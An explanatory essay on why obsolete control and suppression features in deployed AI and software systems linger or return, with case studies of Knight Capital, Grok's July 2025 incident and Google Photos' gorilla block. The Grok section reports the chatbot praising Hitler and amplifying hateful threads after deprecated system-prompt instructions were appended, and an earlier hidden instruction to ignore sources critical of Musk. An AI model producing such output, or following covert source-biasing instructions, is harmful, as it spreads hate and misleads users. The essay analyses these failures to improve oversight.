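# Retiring obsolete control and override features in long-lived deployed AI systems

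## What control features are and how they become obsolete

A control feature is a part of an AI product or robot that stops the system, limits it or overrides what it would otherwise do. Examples include a robot's emergency stop button, a filter that blocks abusive text, and a written instruction that tells a chatbot not to discuss a certain subject. Developers usually add a control because of a particular problem, and the control can easily outlast that problem.

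Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a small example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built an agent for long tasks, meaning a model that uses software tools to work through many steps. Its Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so engineers added resets that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets had become "dead weight". This example is about as harmless as a leftover control can be, because the company that added the resets still understood them and noticed that they were no longer needed.

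A suppression rule is a control feature that blocks one kind of output, such as a label, a name or a topic. An alignment control is meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within what its developer or operator intends, and many suppression rules are also alignment controls. An override replaces the system's decision with someone else's, as when a person presses a button and a robot stops, whatever it would otherwise have done. A test hook is an input or key that developers provide so they can trigger a behaviour during testing.

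Controls also break. A control fails open if the system keeps running without it, and fails closed if the system stops. Which is better depends on what the control protects. Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for a large share of the web, had an outage in which a fault made its filtering software fail closed, so its servers answered visitors with error messages (Cloudflare, 2025). The company is now moving to failing open, so that a corrupt settings file will cause a logged error and leave some traffic unscored instead of taking websites offline, though it expects to let customers choose for some services. Failing open is probably better for a shop, but it may not be for a system whose filter is the only thing between an attacker and something valuable.

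Deprecation means declaring a feature obsolete and moving users off it before it is removed. OpenAI uses the term this way for its models, so a deprecated model has an announced shutdown date and keeps answering requests until then. Google, in a book chapter on its engineering practice, also includes the eventual removal. Retirement is the whole process, from deciding to drop a control to confirming that no deployed copy still has it. End of support is the date after which a maker no longer repairs or updates a product, though the product may well keep running for years.

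### Where a control can sit

The slowest place to change is the model's trained weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Normally only the developer can alter them, and doing so takes more training. (Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with the skill and the computing power can do it to their own copy.)

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a clear example of the delay. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff eventually traced the pattern to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The training had rewarded creature metaphors, and the style had spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI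 removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still used goblin metaphors often.

OpenAI put a rule against mentioning goblins in the written instructions that its coding tool, Codex, gives to the model. Whoever controls that text can edit it in minutes, without retraining the model. Codex users can also remove the rule, because OpenAI published a command that starts the tool with every line mentioning goblins stripped out. Other people may be able to remove any rule that a developer can add this easily, though that does little harm when the rule is about goblins.

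A separate filter or monitor is a second program, often a smaller model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Its owner can update or replace it without changing the main model. But the owner is often another company that offers the filter over the internet, and then everyone who relies on it has to follow that company's timetable.

Controls can also be built into the application, the ordinary software around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness. A harness might hold back an action that is hard to reverse until the user confirms it. Engineers can change such a control with a new release, or faster if they have built in a feature flag, a setting that the program looks up as it runs. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, points out that emergency flags have to work without a new release because operators need them during a crisis. Cloudflare's global configuration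 system sends changes to every server in its network within seconds.

Firmware, the software stored on a device to run its basic functions, is much slower to update. The maker may write a fix in a day, but the fix has to reach every device, and some owners will never install it.

Hardware is even harder to change. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for its RBQ robot describes a push button on the robot's rear that anyone within reach can press, alongside a stop command in an app and automatic stops for a low battery or a detected fall. Nobody can alter the button over a network, which protects it from remote attackers but also means that a technician has to work on the robot in person to correct a bad design.

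Developers can respond to one problem by adding controls in several of these places at once. OpenAI's goblin fix is partly in the training process and partly in the instructions. When OpenAI releases a Codex model without the goblin habit, the line in the instructions will be unnecessary, and somebody will have to remember that it is there.

### How a control becomes obsolete

A control feature becomes obsolete most simply when the danger it guards against goes away, as happened with Anthropic's context resets. Anthropic concludes more generally that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that each more capable model makes some of them false.

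Sometimes the danger remains but the system under the control has changed. Cutting the power is a good way to stop a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that the same stop makes a walking humanoid fall, which may be worse than the hazard that made someone press the button. People still need a way to stop the robot, but it has to be a different one, and ISO, the international standards body, is drafting a separate safety standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. Software changes in the same way, but less visibly. In December 2025 Cloudflare raised the amount of each web request that its firewall holds in memory for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and found that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size.

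A control can also become obsolete when a better one replaces it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a new moderation filter for developers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as more accurate than its predecessor, especially outside English, and able to check images as well as text. The old filter stayed available for another thirteen months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the notice to developers on 28 April 2025 and the shutdown on 27 October. Such overlap is sensible because replacements rarely match what they replace. Google warns that engineers have to re-examine every use of the old system in light of the new one. A website that had tuned its blocking thresholds to the old filter's scores, for example, would have had to recheck them. Google also notes that age alone doesn't make software obsolete, since some decades-old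 software is still excellent.

A control can also become obsolete because its owner stops supporting it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to an alternative. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. That may be right for many publishers, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the service the de facto standard for automatically measuring toxicity in several research fields and describe a structural dependence on it. Abusive comments have not stopped, so people who relied on Perspective for protection need a compensating control, which is a different safeguard that takes over the protective work of one that is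 being withdrawn or that nobody can repair.

Features also lose their owners without any announcement. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that when Uber tried to clear out old feature flags, the author of a flag was often hard to identify and might have changed teams or left the company. Google admits that some of its actively used projects have no clear owner. Controls are probably no exception, since people pay little attention to a safeguard when nothing is going wrong.

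### What an obsolete control does if it stays

An obsolete control feature may keep acting when it should not. Anthropic's resets could limit a model after they are no longer necessary, and an old-style power cut could make a humanoid robot fall on the person the cut was meant to protect.

An obsolete control feature may be dormant, meaning that nobody uses it any more but it is still present and can be activated. Barik and colleagues worried about this at Uber, where an error in the system that manages feature flags could reactivate supposedly dead code. MITRE's *Dead Code Elimination*, part of a catalogue of computer-security defences, warns that an attacker may also find a way to force the old code to run. Test hooks are an obvious candidate for dormant code, and NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* tells developers to remove test code before release.

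A control may also appear to work when it doesn't. Apple's software for encrypted connections had such a flaw in 2014. A stray line reading "goto fail" sat just above the check on the digital signature that proves a server's identity. The line was indented as if it belonged to the condition before it, but it ran every time and skipped the check. SEI CERT, which publishes rules for secure programming, lists the flaw under dead code, and the signature check was technically dead code, since it could never run. But the check was badly needed, and anyone who found it with a tool for spotting unreachable code and deleted it would have made the security hole permanent.

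A monitor can become obsolete without a programming error. A stale monitor still runs and produces reports that look normal, but it has lost accuracy because the system it tracks has changed.

### Telling an obsolete control from an idle one

Engineers have good reasons to clear out old controls. Google, for example, treats code as a liability because somebody has to maintain it for as long as it exists. But a good emergency control sits unused nearly all the time, so engineers can't tell from usage records alone whether a shutdown switch that has never fired will ever be needed.

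Some common definitions of dead code don't distinguish code that cannot run from code that has not yet run. NASA counts any code that is never used during runtime, treats "dead" and "dormant" as fundamentally the same, and advises removal where possible. Read literally, that includes a shutdown switch on any mission that never needs it. A narrower definition helps. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of XYQ*, a working paper for an international standards group, reserves "dead and deactivated code" for code that can never execute, which excludes a shutdown switch that has not been used but still could be.

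Automatic clean-up makes it easier to delete a control that is still needed. Uber's tool, Piranha, runs weekly, finds flags whose settings nobody has changed for some period (eight weeks, for example), and drafts the code change that would delete them. It had removed around two thousand flags when Barik and colleagues wrote about it. Some of the flags it picks out are kill switches, which Uber keeps so that it can turn off a faulty minor feature from its servers before the fault crashes the whole app. The tool therefore only proposes deletions, and the flag's original author can refuse them. Barik and colleagues also say, plausibly, that most flags do not end up as kill switches, so the tool will usually be right. But a kill switch on a healthy feature would also go unchanged for eight weeks, and the safeguard depends on an author who may have left.

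Anthropic's advice to prune a harness by asking "what can I stop doing?" has a weakness when applied to the whole harness. Context resets made up for something the model did badly, so a better model made them pointless. But the value of asking for confirmation before an irreversible action depends on how much damage a mistake would do as well as how often the model makes one. A more capable model may need to ask less often, but its remaining mistakes would do as much damage as before. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying that dedicated controls can still be worth having for certain high-stakes actions.

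Usage records can't settle whether a control is obsolete, so the next thing to try is switching it off to see what happens. Google does this with systems it intends to remove, through planned outages of increasing length, which often reveal users nobody knew about. This test would work well on the goblin rule, because you could delete the line and count how often goblins are mentioned. It tells you almost nothing about an emergency control, because nothing breaks unless an emergency happens during the outage.

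Those controls are better tested by setting them off on purpose. Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 shows why, and how thorough the test has to be. Engineers wanted to turn off a testing tool that could not handle larger requests, so they used a kill switch built for disabling misbehaving firewall rules. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that triggers a further group of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for years caused a crash when a later step looked for the skipped rule's results and found none. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected sites that account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

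A successful drill shows that a control works, but not that anyone needs it. Judging the need seems to require knowing what the control is for. In its guidance on unused code, NASA asks engineers to analyze what the code does and the costs and benefits of keeping or removing it, and to justify in writing any code they keep. This is easy enough when the person who added the control is still around to ask. When that person has left, someone has to work out the original danger again, and check whether it still exists, before deleting anything.

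## Retired instructions switched back on: Knight Capital in 2012 and Grok in 2025

Uber's engineers feared that an error could reactivate dead code. This had already happened at Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm, on the morning of 1 August 2012, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Something similar seems to have happened in July 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to xAI, an update put retired instructions back into the text that the model receives, and Grok publicly praised Hitler for part of a day.

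The Knight case is easier to learn from because a regulator investigated it and published its findings. Most of what outsiders know about how the Grok failure happened internally comes from xAI.

### Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The main source on its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order as a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

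The trouble was in SMARS, the program that routed Knight's orders. SMARS took in a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller orders (its "children") to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available. Such a program must stop sending child orders once they have filled the parent, for example by buying all 1,000 shares a customer wanted.

SMARS had a function called Power Peg that sent child orders to fill a parent order. A counter added up the shares the child orders had traded, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the rest of the system could still call it.

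In 2005 Knight wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which disabled it for Power Peg. Nobody noticed, because nobody was using Power Peg and Knight didn't retest it after the move. From then on, Power Peg could start but could not detect when to stop.

Power Peg was an ordinary trading function, and its control feature was the counter, which broke seven years before anyone needed it. A dormant feature can become more dangerous without anyone meaning to change it, because engineers keep changing the code around it. An engineer who remembered Power Peg from 2003, when it still stopped as it should, might reasonably have thought it harmless to leave on the servers.

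Power Peg came back into use because of a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The SEC approved the program on 3 July 2012, about four weeks before it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Power Peg had been removed from every server, because the flag would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

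Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages normally helps expose a fault on the first few machines before it reaches the rest. It probably couldn't have helped here because the program that used the flag didn't begin until 1 August, and until then the eighth server would have appeared to work normally.

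From about 8:01 a.m. that day, one of Knight's internal systems responded to some customers' orders for pre-market trading with automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier, so anyone who read an email and recognized the name would have had good reason to investigate. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

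When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors paid or received the wrong price.

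Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They had an obvious reason to suspect the new code, since it was its first day in use, and going back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad update. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, so the seven servers began behaving like the eighth. To go back safely, Knight would have had to clear the flag on incoming orders first or stop taking those orders.

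Other controls might have limited the damage. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but the SEC found that it had no adequate ones after that point, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A price limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the account filling up, but their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts, and didn't show the limits, so they had to remember them. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The firm could clearly have built an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had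 one for certain strategies.

Knight had a smaller warning of the same general kind in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery drill, one of its desks kept using the drill's test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but didn't ask whether leftovers in its other systems could cause similar problems. Its compliance reviews were also narrow. In the initial one, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which doesn't help when the broken control belongs to a function everyone has forgotten.

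Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. Both points seem right, but retesting is a lot to expect for code that nobody uses. Anyone at Knight who had thought about Power Peg carefully enough to retest it would probably have done better to delete it.

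### Grok's sixteen hours

Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply from the chatbot. Developers steer chatbots like Grok with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. On 12 July 2025, xAI explained in a series of posts what had gone wrong with Grok's system prompt. *Groks instructies* reproduces the posts in full.

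At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot, which presumably means software that handles a post before it reaches the model. The update unintentionally appended a set of deprecated instructions. xAI says the language model itself was not the cause.

Several of the eleven instructions were harmless or even protective. They told Grok not to promise users that it would take any action, to make clear when it was guessing, and to reply in the language of the post. Others gave it a personality, telling it to be "maximally based" (slang for saying what you think regardless of who minds), to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

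*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) gives examples of what followed on 8 July. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress complained that Grok had used a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

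xAI's staff noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. The old instructions had then been active for just over 16 hours, at least three of them after staff knew that something was wrong. The shutdown may not have been complete at first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Grok No*, passed on reports that Grok could still reply with images.

xAI looked for the instructions at fault using ablation, in which engineers remove one part of a system, run it again and see whether the fault goes away. This is quick with a prompt, because engineers can delete a line, replay the same posts and compare the replies. xAI blamed three lines, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another was the instruction to reflect the post's tone, and the last told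 it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

This is plausible, because an engaging reply that matches the tone of a hateful thread is likely to be hateful. Removing one line at a time works well if a single line causes the fault. But if either of two lines is enough to cause it, removing just one changes nothing, and if the fault needs both lines, removing either one fixes it. xAI mentions "multiple ablations and experiments", so it may well have tried combinations, but its posts give no figures for how often the bot misbehaved with and without each line.

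According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system". It also said it had rerun its tests, this time with simulations of the threads that had triggered the bot's behavior, and had added monitoring and new steps before each release. It promised to publish the new system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, that prompt told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always to assume bias in the media and on X.

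### How far to believe xAI

A company in xAI's position would rather blame an accident with old code than a decision it had just made, and xAI had recently made changes that could also be blamed. Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had "improved" significantly. By 6 July, xAI's current prompt instructed the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the prompt also instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. eWeek described several updates to the prompts between Sunday 6 July and Tuesday 8 July. After the incident, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from its public prompts, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted. In its explanation of 12 July, xAI blamed only the retired text.

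The timing is a bigger problem for xAI. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* cites a 6 July report of Grok reciting conspiracy theories about Jewish executives in Hollywood. Amin (2025), in *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok*, covered Grok's remarks about "Jewish execs" at 8:26 a.m. Indian time on 7 July, about 27 hours before the update that xAI describes. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. So something had already changed the bot's answers before the deprecated instructions returned, and the new prompt is an obvious candidate. The praise for Hitler came on 8 July, inside xAI's 16 hours, so the old instructions may explain why Grok got so much worse that day.

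Some observers doubted that a prompt could have done this. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was more likely to be the cause than a line in the system prompt. Mowshowitz was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing like it, and leaned towards fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as the explanation. But both commented before xAI published its explanation, and were judging a single line in the public prompt. Their doubts are less convincing when applied to eleven lines that include an instruction to match the tone of the thread.

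In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up*, Read discusses a suggestion by Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch. Early in the episode, the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to often look up Musk's opinions before giving its own. This similarity is only weak evidence that Grok 4 was already running on X.

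The best evidence for xAI's account is that the private version of Grok, which users reach through a separate tab, seemed to behave normally throughout. If it ran on the same model, which outsiders can't confirm, the fault must have been in something specific to the public bot, such as its prompt.

Later tests by the New York Times also lend xAI some support. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used over time. By the 11 July version, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A few lines of text can evidently change its answers a good deal, although moving to the right on tax policy is a much smaller change than praising Hitler.

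Two things probably combined to cause this. xAI had deliberately made the bot more provocative, and the old instructions then made it copy the people who were provoking it. Walls noticed that the recent revision of the prompt had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. If those lines had once restrained the old instructions, the parallel with Knight is close, because in both cases old material came back after its safeguard was gone. But nobody outside xAI can say which instructions originally ran together.

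### The public record of Grok's prompts

Outsiders could check some of this because of an earlier failure. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to almost anything, including a video of a cat drinking water (The Verge, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*). Fortune (2025) reported that in February an employee had, without asking anyone for confirmation, added an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

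After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. The July failure came less than two months later, when a change to other software added the text. This did not necessarily break the promise, which was about people editing the prompt. But reviewing the prompt protects very little if a program can append instructions afterwards.

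The repository partly supports xAI's story. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* shows that the prompt xAI published in May contained the "extremely skeptical" passage in almost the same words as the deprecated set, so at least one of the instructions was old. But Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending politically correct people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI may have retired that line before it began publishing in May, or it may have used the line without publishing it; the repository doesn't show which.

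Willison called xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand "clearly not adequate" and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. That would be an improvement, but it might still have missed the July failure, because publishing the official prompt file would not reveal text that another program adds later. xAI would have to publish the prompt exactly as the model receives it.

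The repository seems to have fallen out of use. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025 shows the prompts were last updated on 2 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page on a site that tracks such projects, lists the latest change as six months old. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published its chat products' system prompts.

New problems appeared within days of the July repairs. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) recorded xAI's fix, a new instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, to which xAI later added "even when asked". xAI had already deleted the old instructions, but what people had written about their results was still online and turning up in the searches of Grok 4, a newer model.

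The "politically incorrect" line was also hard to remove. xAI had deleted the permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found that Grok 4's prompt still contained such a permission. On 15 July, according to the New York Times analysis, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. This was apparently deliberate, so it does not show that the repaired software failed. It does suggest that xAI's emergency deletion was temporary, and that removing an instruction from one product is little evidence that it is gone from the others.

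Later, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions for its characters, including one telling Grok to be a "crazy conspiracist". The exposure was careless, but neither it nor the other later incidents involved old instructions returning by accident, so they are weak evidence about whether xAI fixed the fault it described.

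### Why testing missed both

At Knight, a reused flag activated dead code. The flag's effect depended on which code a server had, and an order with the flag set would start Power Peg on the eighth server every time. An engineer with the source code and a list of the code installed on each server could have predicted this.

According to xAI, old text re-entered a prompt, which works differently from Knight's code. The model processes every line it receives, so a leftover instruction takes effect as soon as a program includes it. Its effect depends on the other instructions, the model and the conversation. The order to match a post's tone might do no harm in a thread about baseball. Engineers could read all eleven lines that xAI listed and still not foresee that the bot would call itself MechaHitler.

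Tests before a release mostly check that the new version works. Knight's new code handled orders correctly on seven servers until staff uninstalled it. It would have passed any test on a properly updated machine, because the fault could occur only on a machine that still had the old code, and nobody knew that such a machine existed.

xAI describes a fairly thorough routine for new versions of its model. Staff evaluate the model by itself, then connect it to the bot and test the two together with the bot's own prompt, using a range of personas found on X. But the update of 7 July was a change to surrounding code, and xAI does not say whether it went through these tests. If it did, the testers may have used the official prompt without the appended text. Or they may have used the right text but no threads hateful enough to bring out the problem, which would fit with xAI's decision to simulate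 such threads afterwards.

Checking what was running would have had a better chance of catching these problems. Knight could have compared the software on its eight servers and found the one that differed. xAI could have logged the complete text sent to the model and raised an alarm whenever it differed from the approved version. Neither check requires anyone to predict what the old material will do, which helps when the people who wrote it have left. Checking every server would have shown that Power Peg was still there, though not that it had lost its counter.

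Checking the output just before it was sent would also have helped. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at the point where SMARS sent its orders to the market. Messing said of Grok that, at the very least, he would have had a separate model look for hate speech in its replies. During the incident, xAI announced that it had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", so any earlier check was evidently inadequate. Such a filter can catch a bad reply whether the cause is an old instruction, a new one or the model's training, so xAI would not have needed to identify the cause before stopping the posts.

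## Blocks added after a scandal: gorillas in Google Photos and names in ChatGPT

xAI had at least tried to retire the instructions that came back to Grok. Many suppression rules never get that far. A company adds a rule in a hurry after an embarrassing mistake, and the rule is still running years later. Google blocked the label "gorilla" in its photo app in 2015 and was still blocking it in 2023. OpenAI probably began blocking certain people's names in ChatGPT in 2023, and the app still couldn't say at least one of them two years later.

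### Gorillas in Google Photos

Google launched Google Photos in May 2015. The app sorts pictures by what they show, so a user can type "dog" and find every photo of a dog. A couple of months later, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had tagged pictures of him with a Black friend as "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. Two former Google employees said the company had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few staff to try the feature before launch (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, The New York Times, 2023).

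Google apologized and stopped the app from labeling anything as a gorilla. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* quotes Google's promise to work on longer-term fixes, including "words to be careful about in photos of people" and "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". The first would have been a narrower rule that applied only to photos with people in them. The promise, at least as PetaPixel quotes it, had no deadline.

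For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters loaded the app with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. It found pandas and poodles easily but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans worked. Searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys also worked if the user left out the word "monkey". This is good evidence that the app could recognize the animals and that Google was blocking words. Google confirmed that it had censored "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was by then blocking the other three words too. A spokesperson said that image labeling was still "nowhere near perfect".

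The New York Times ran a much smaller test in 2023, with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. The app had found baboons and orangutans in 2018, so the block had apparently grown. The test was too small to rule out that the app had simply missed the few baboons in the collection, but a Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that the company had prevented the app from labeling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The only primates the app could still find were lemurs, which look much less like people. In eight years, the block had expanded from one word to nearly the whole primate order, while image recognition had improved enormously.

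Apple's photo app had the same gap, and Apple declined to explain it. When reporters searched the app for "gorilla", it returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape.

Google did not apply the block everywhere. WIRED noted in 2018 that some of Google's other publicly available systems could detect gorillas, including one from its cloud-computing division. In 2023, Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a photo, did not name a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas, so it had evidently matched the animal and only the name was blocked. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated to The New York Times that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

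Nobody seems to have published a test since then, so it's unclear whether the block still exists at the end of 2026. The Museum of Failure's undated web page *Google PHOTOS* says the block was still there "nearly a decade later", but this may only repeat the 2023 finding.

Google has meanwhile rebuilt the app's search around Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. The new search, Ask Photos, can handle questions such as what the user ate on a trip to Barcelona. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains that it first shows a page of results, which the Gemini models then work to narrow down if the request is complicated. Marzan (2025) announced in *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* that more users were getting it. Some of them disliked it, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026)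 reported in March that Google would add a switch back to the classic search.

This makes the state of the block harder to guess. Google says it has brought "the best of" the classic search into Ask Photos, and it could have carried over the old blocked labels too. A search for "gorilla" might then show an empty first page, after which Gemini might or might not find the animals. Google could also have written a new rule for Gemini. Finding out would require testing both kinds of search, because finding gorillas with one would be only weak evidence that the other can find them.

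### When a correct label is worth the risk

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla and that getting it wrong perpetuates a harmful stereotype.

Suppose that a correct gorilla label is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one does harm *h*, and each label the app shows has probability *p* of being wrong. The average value of a label is then (1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*, which is positive only when *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If one racist insult from a photo app is as bad as 100,000 successful gorilla searches are good, Google should remove the block only when fewer than about one gorilla label in 100,000 is wrong.

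That standard is more demanding than it looks, because there are far more photos of people than of gorillas. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 20 photos of people, there would be 10 billion such photos, and if one user in 500 had a single photo of a gorilla, there would be a million of those. If the app labeled every gorilla correctly, a limit of one error in 100,000 labels would allow about ten false labels, or one for every billion photos of people. An error rate of one in a million photos of people would be excellent for most purposes, but here it would produce 10,000 insults. By the same assumptions, these would do a thousand times as much harm as the million correct labels did good.

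Mitchell made much the same point when she said that with billions of users, even a failure that affects one person in a billion will come to light. There is also some evidence that the original problem could recur. A former Google employee told The New York Times that years after the scandal, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, though Google rushed out a fix before customers had the product. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 case in which a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer was labeled "gun".

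So a blanket block was sensible in 2015, and the calculation gives Google a decent reason for having kept it. But the result depends heavily on *h*, which nobody has measured. If the insult is only 1,000 times as bad as a successful search is good, the break-even rate rises to about one error in 1,000. And *p* should include only errors that do this kind of harm, which excludes labeling a chimpanzee as a gorilla, since hardly anyone minds that.

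The calculation also compares only two options, blocking the label everywhere and not blocking it at all. Google could instead show the label only when a separate detector finds no person in the photo, which is roughly what it had in mind in 2015 with its "words to be careful about". If the detector overlooks one person in 1,000, the 10,000 insults in the example fall to ten, which is about break-even. A picture of a child in front of the gorilla enclosure would lose its label, but a more serious worry is that the two systems might fail together. If Google trained both on too few photos of Black people, the detector would tend to overlook the same people the labeling system gets wrong, and the insults would fall by much less than a factor of 1,000.

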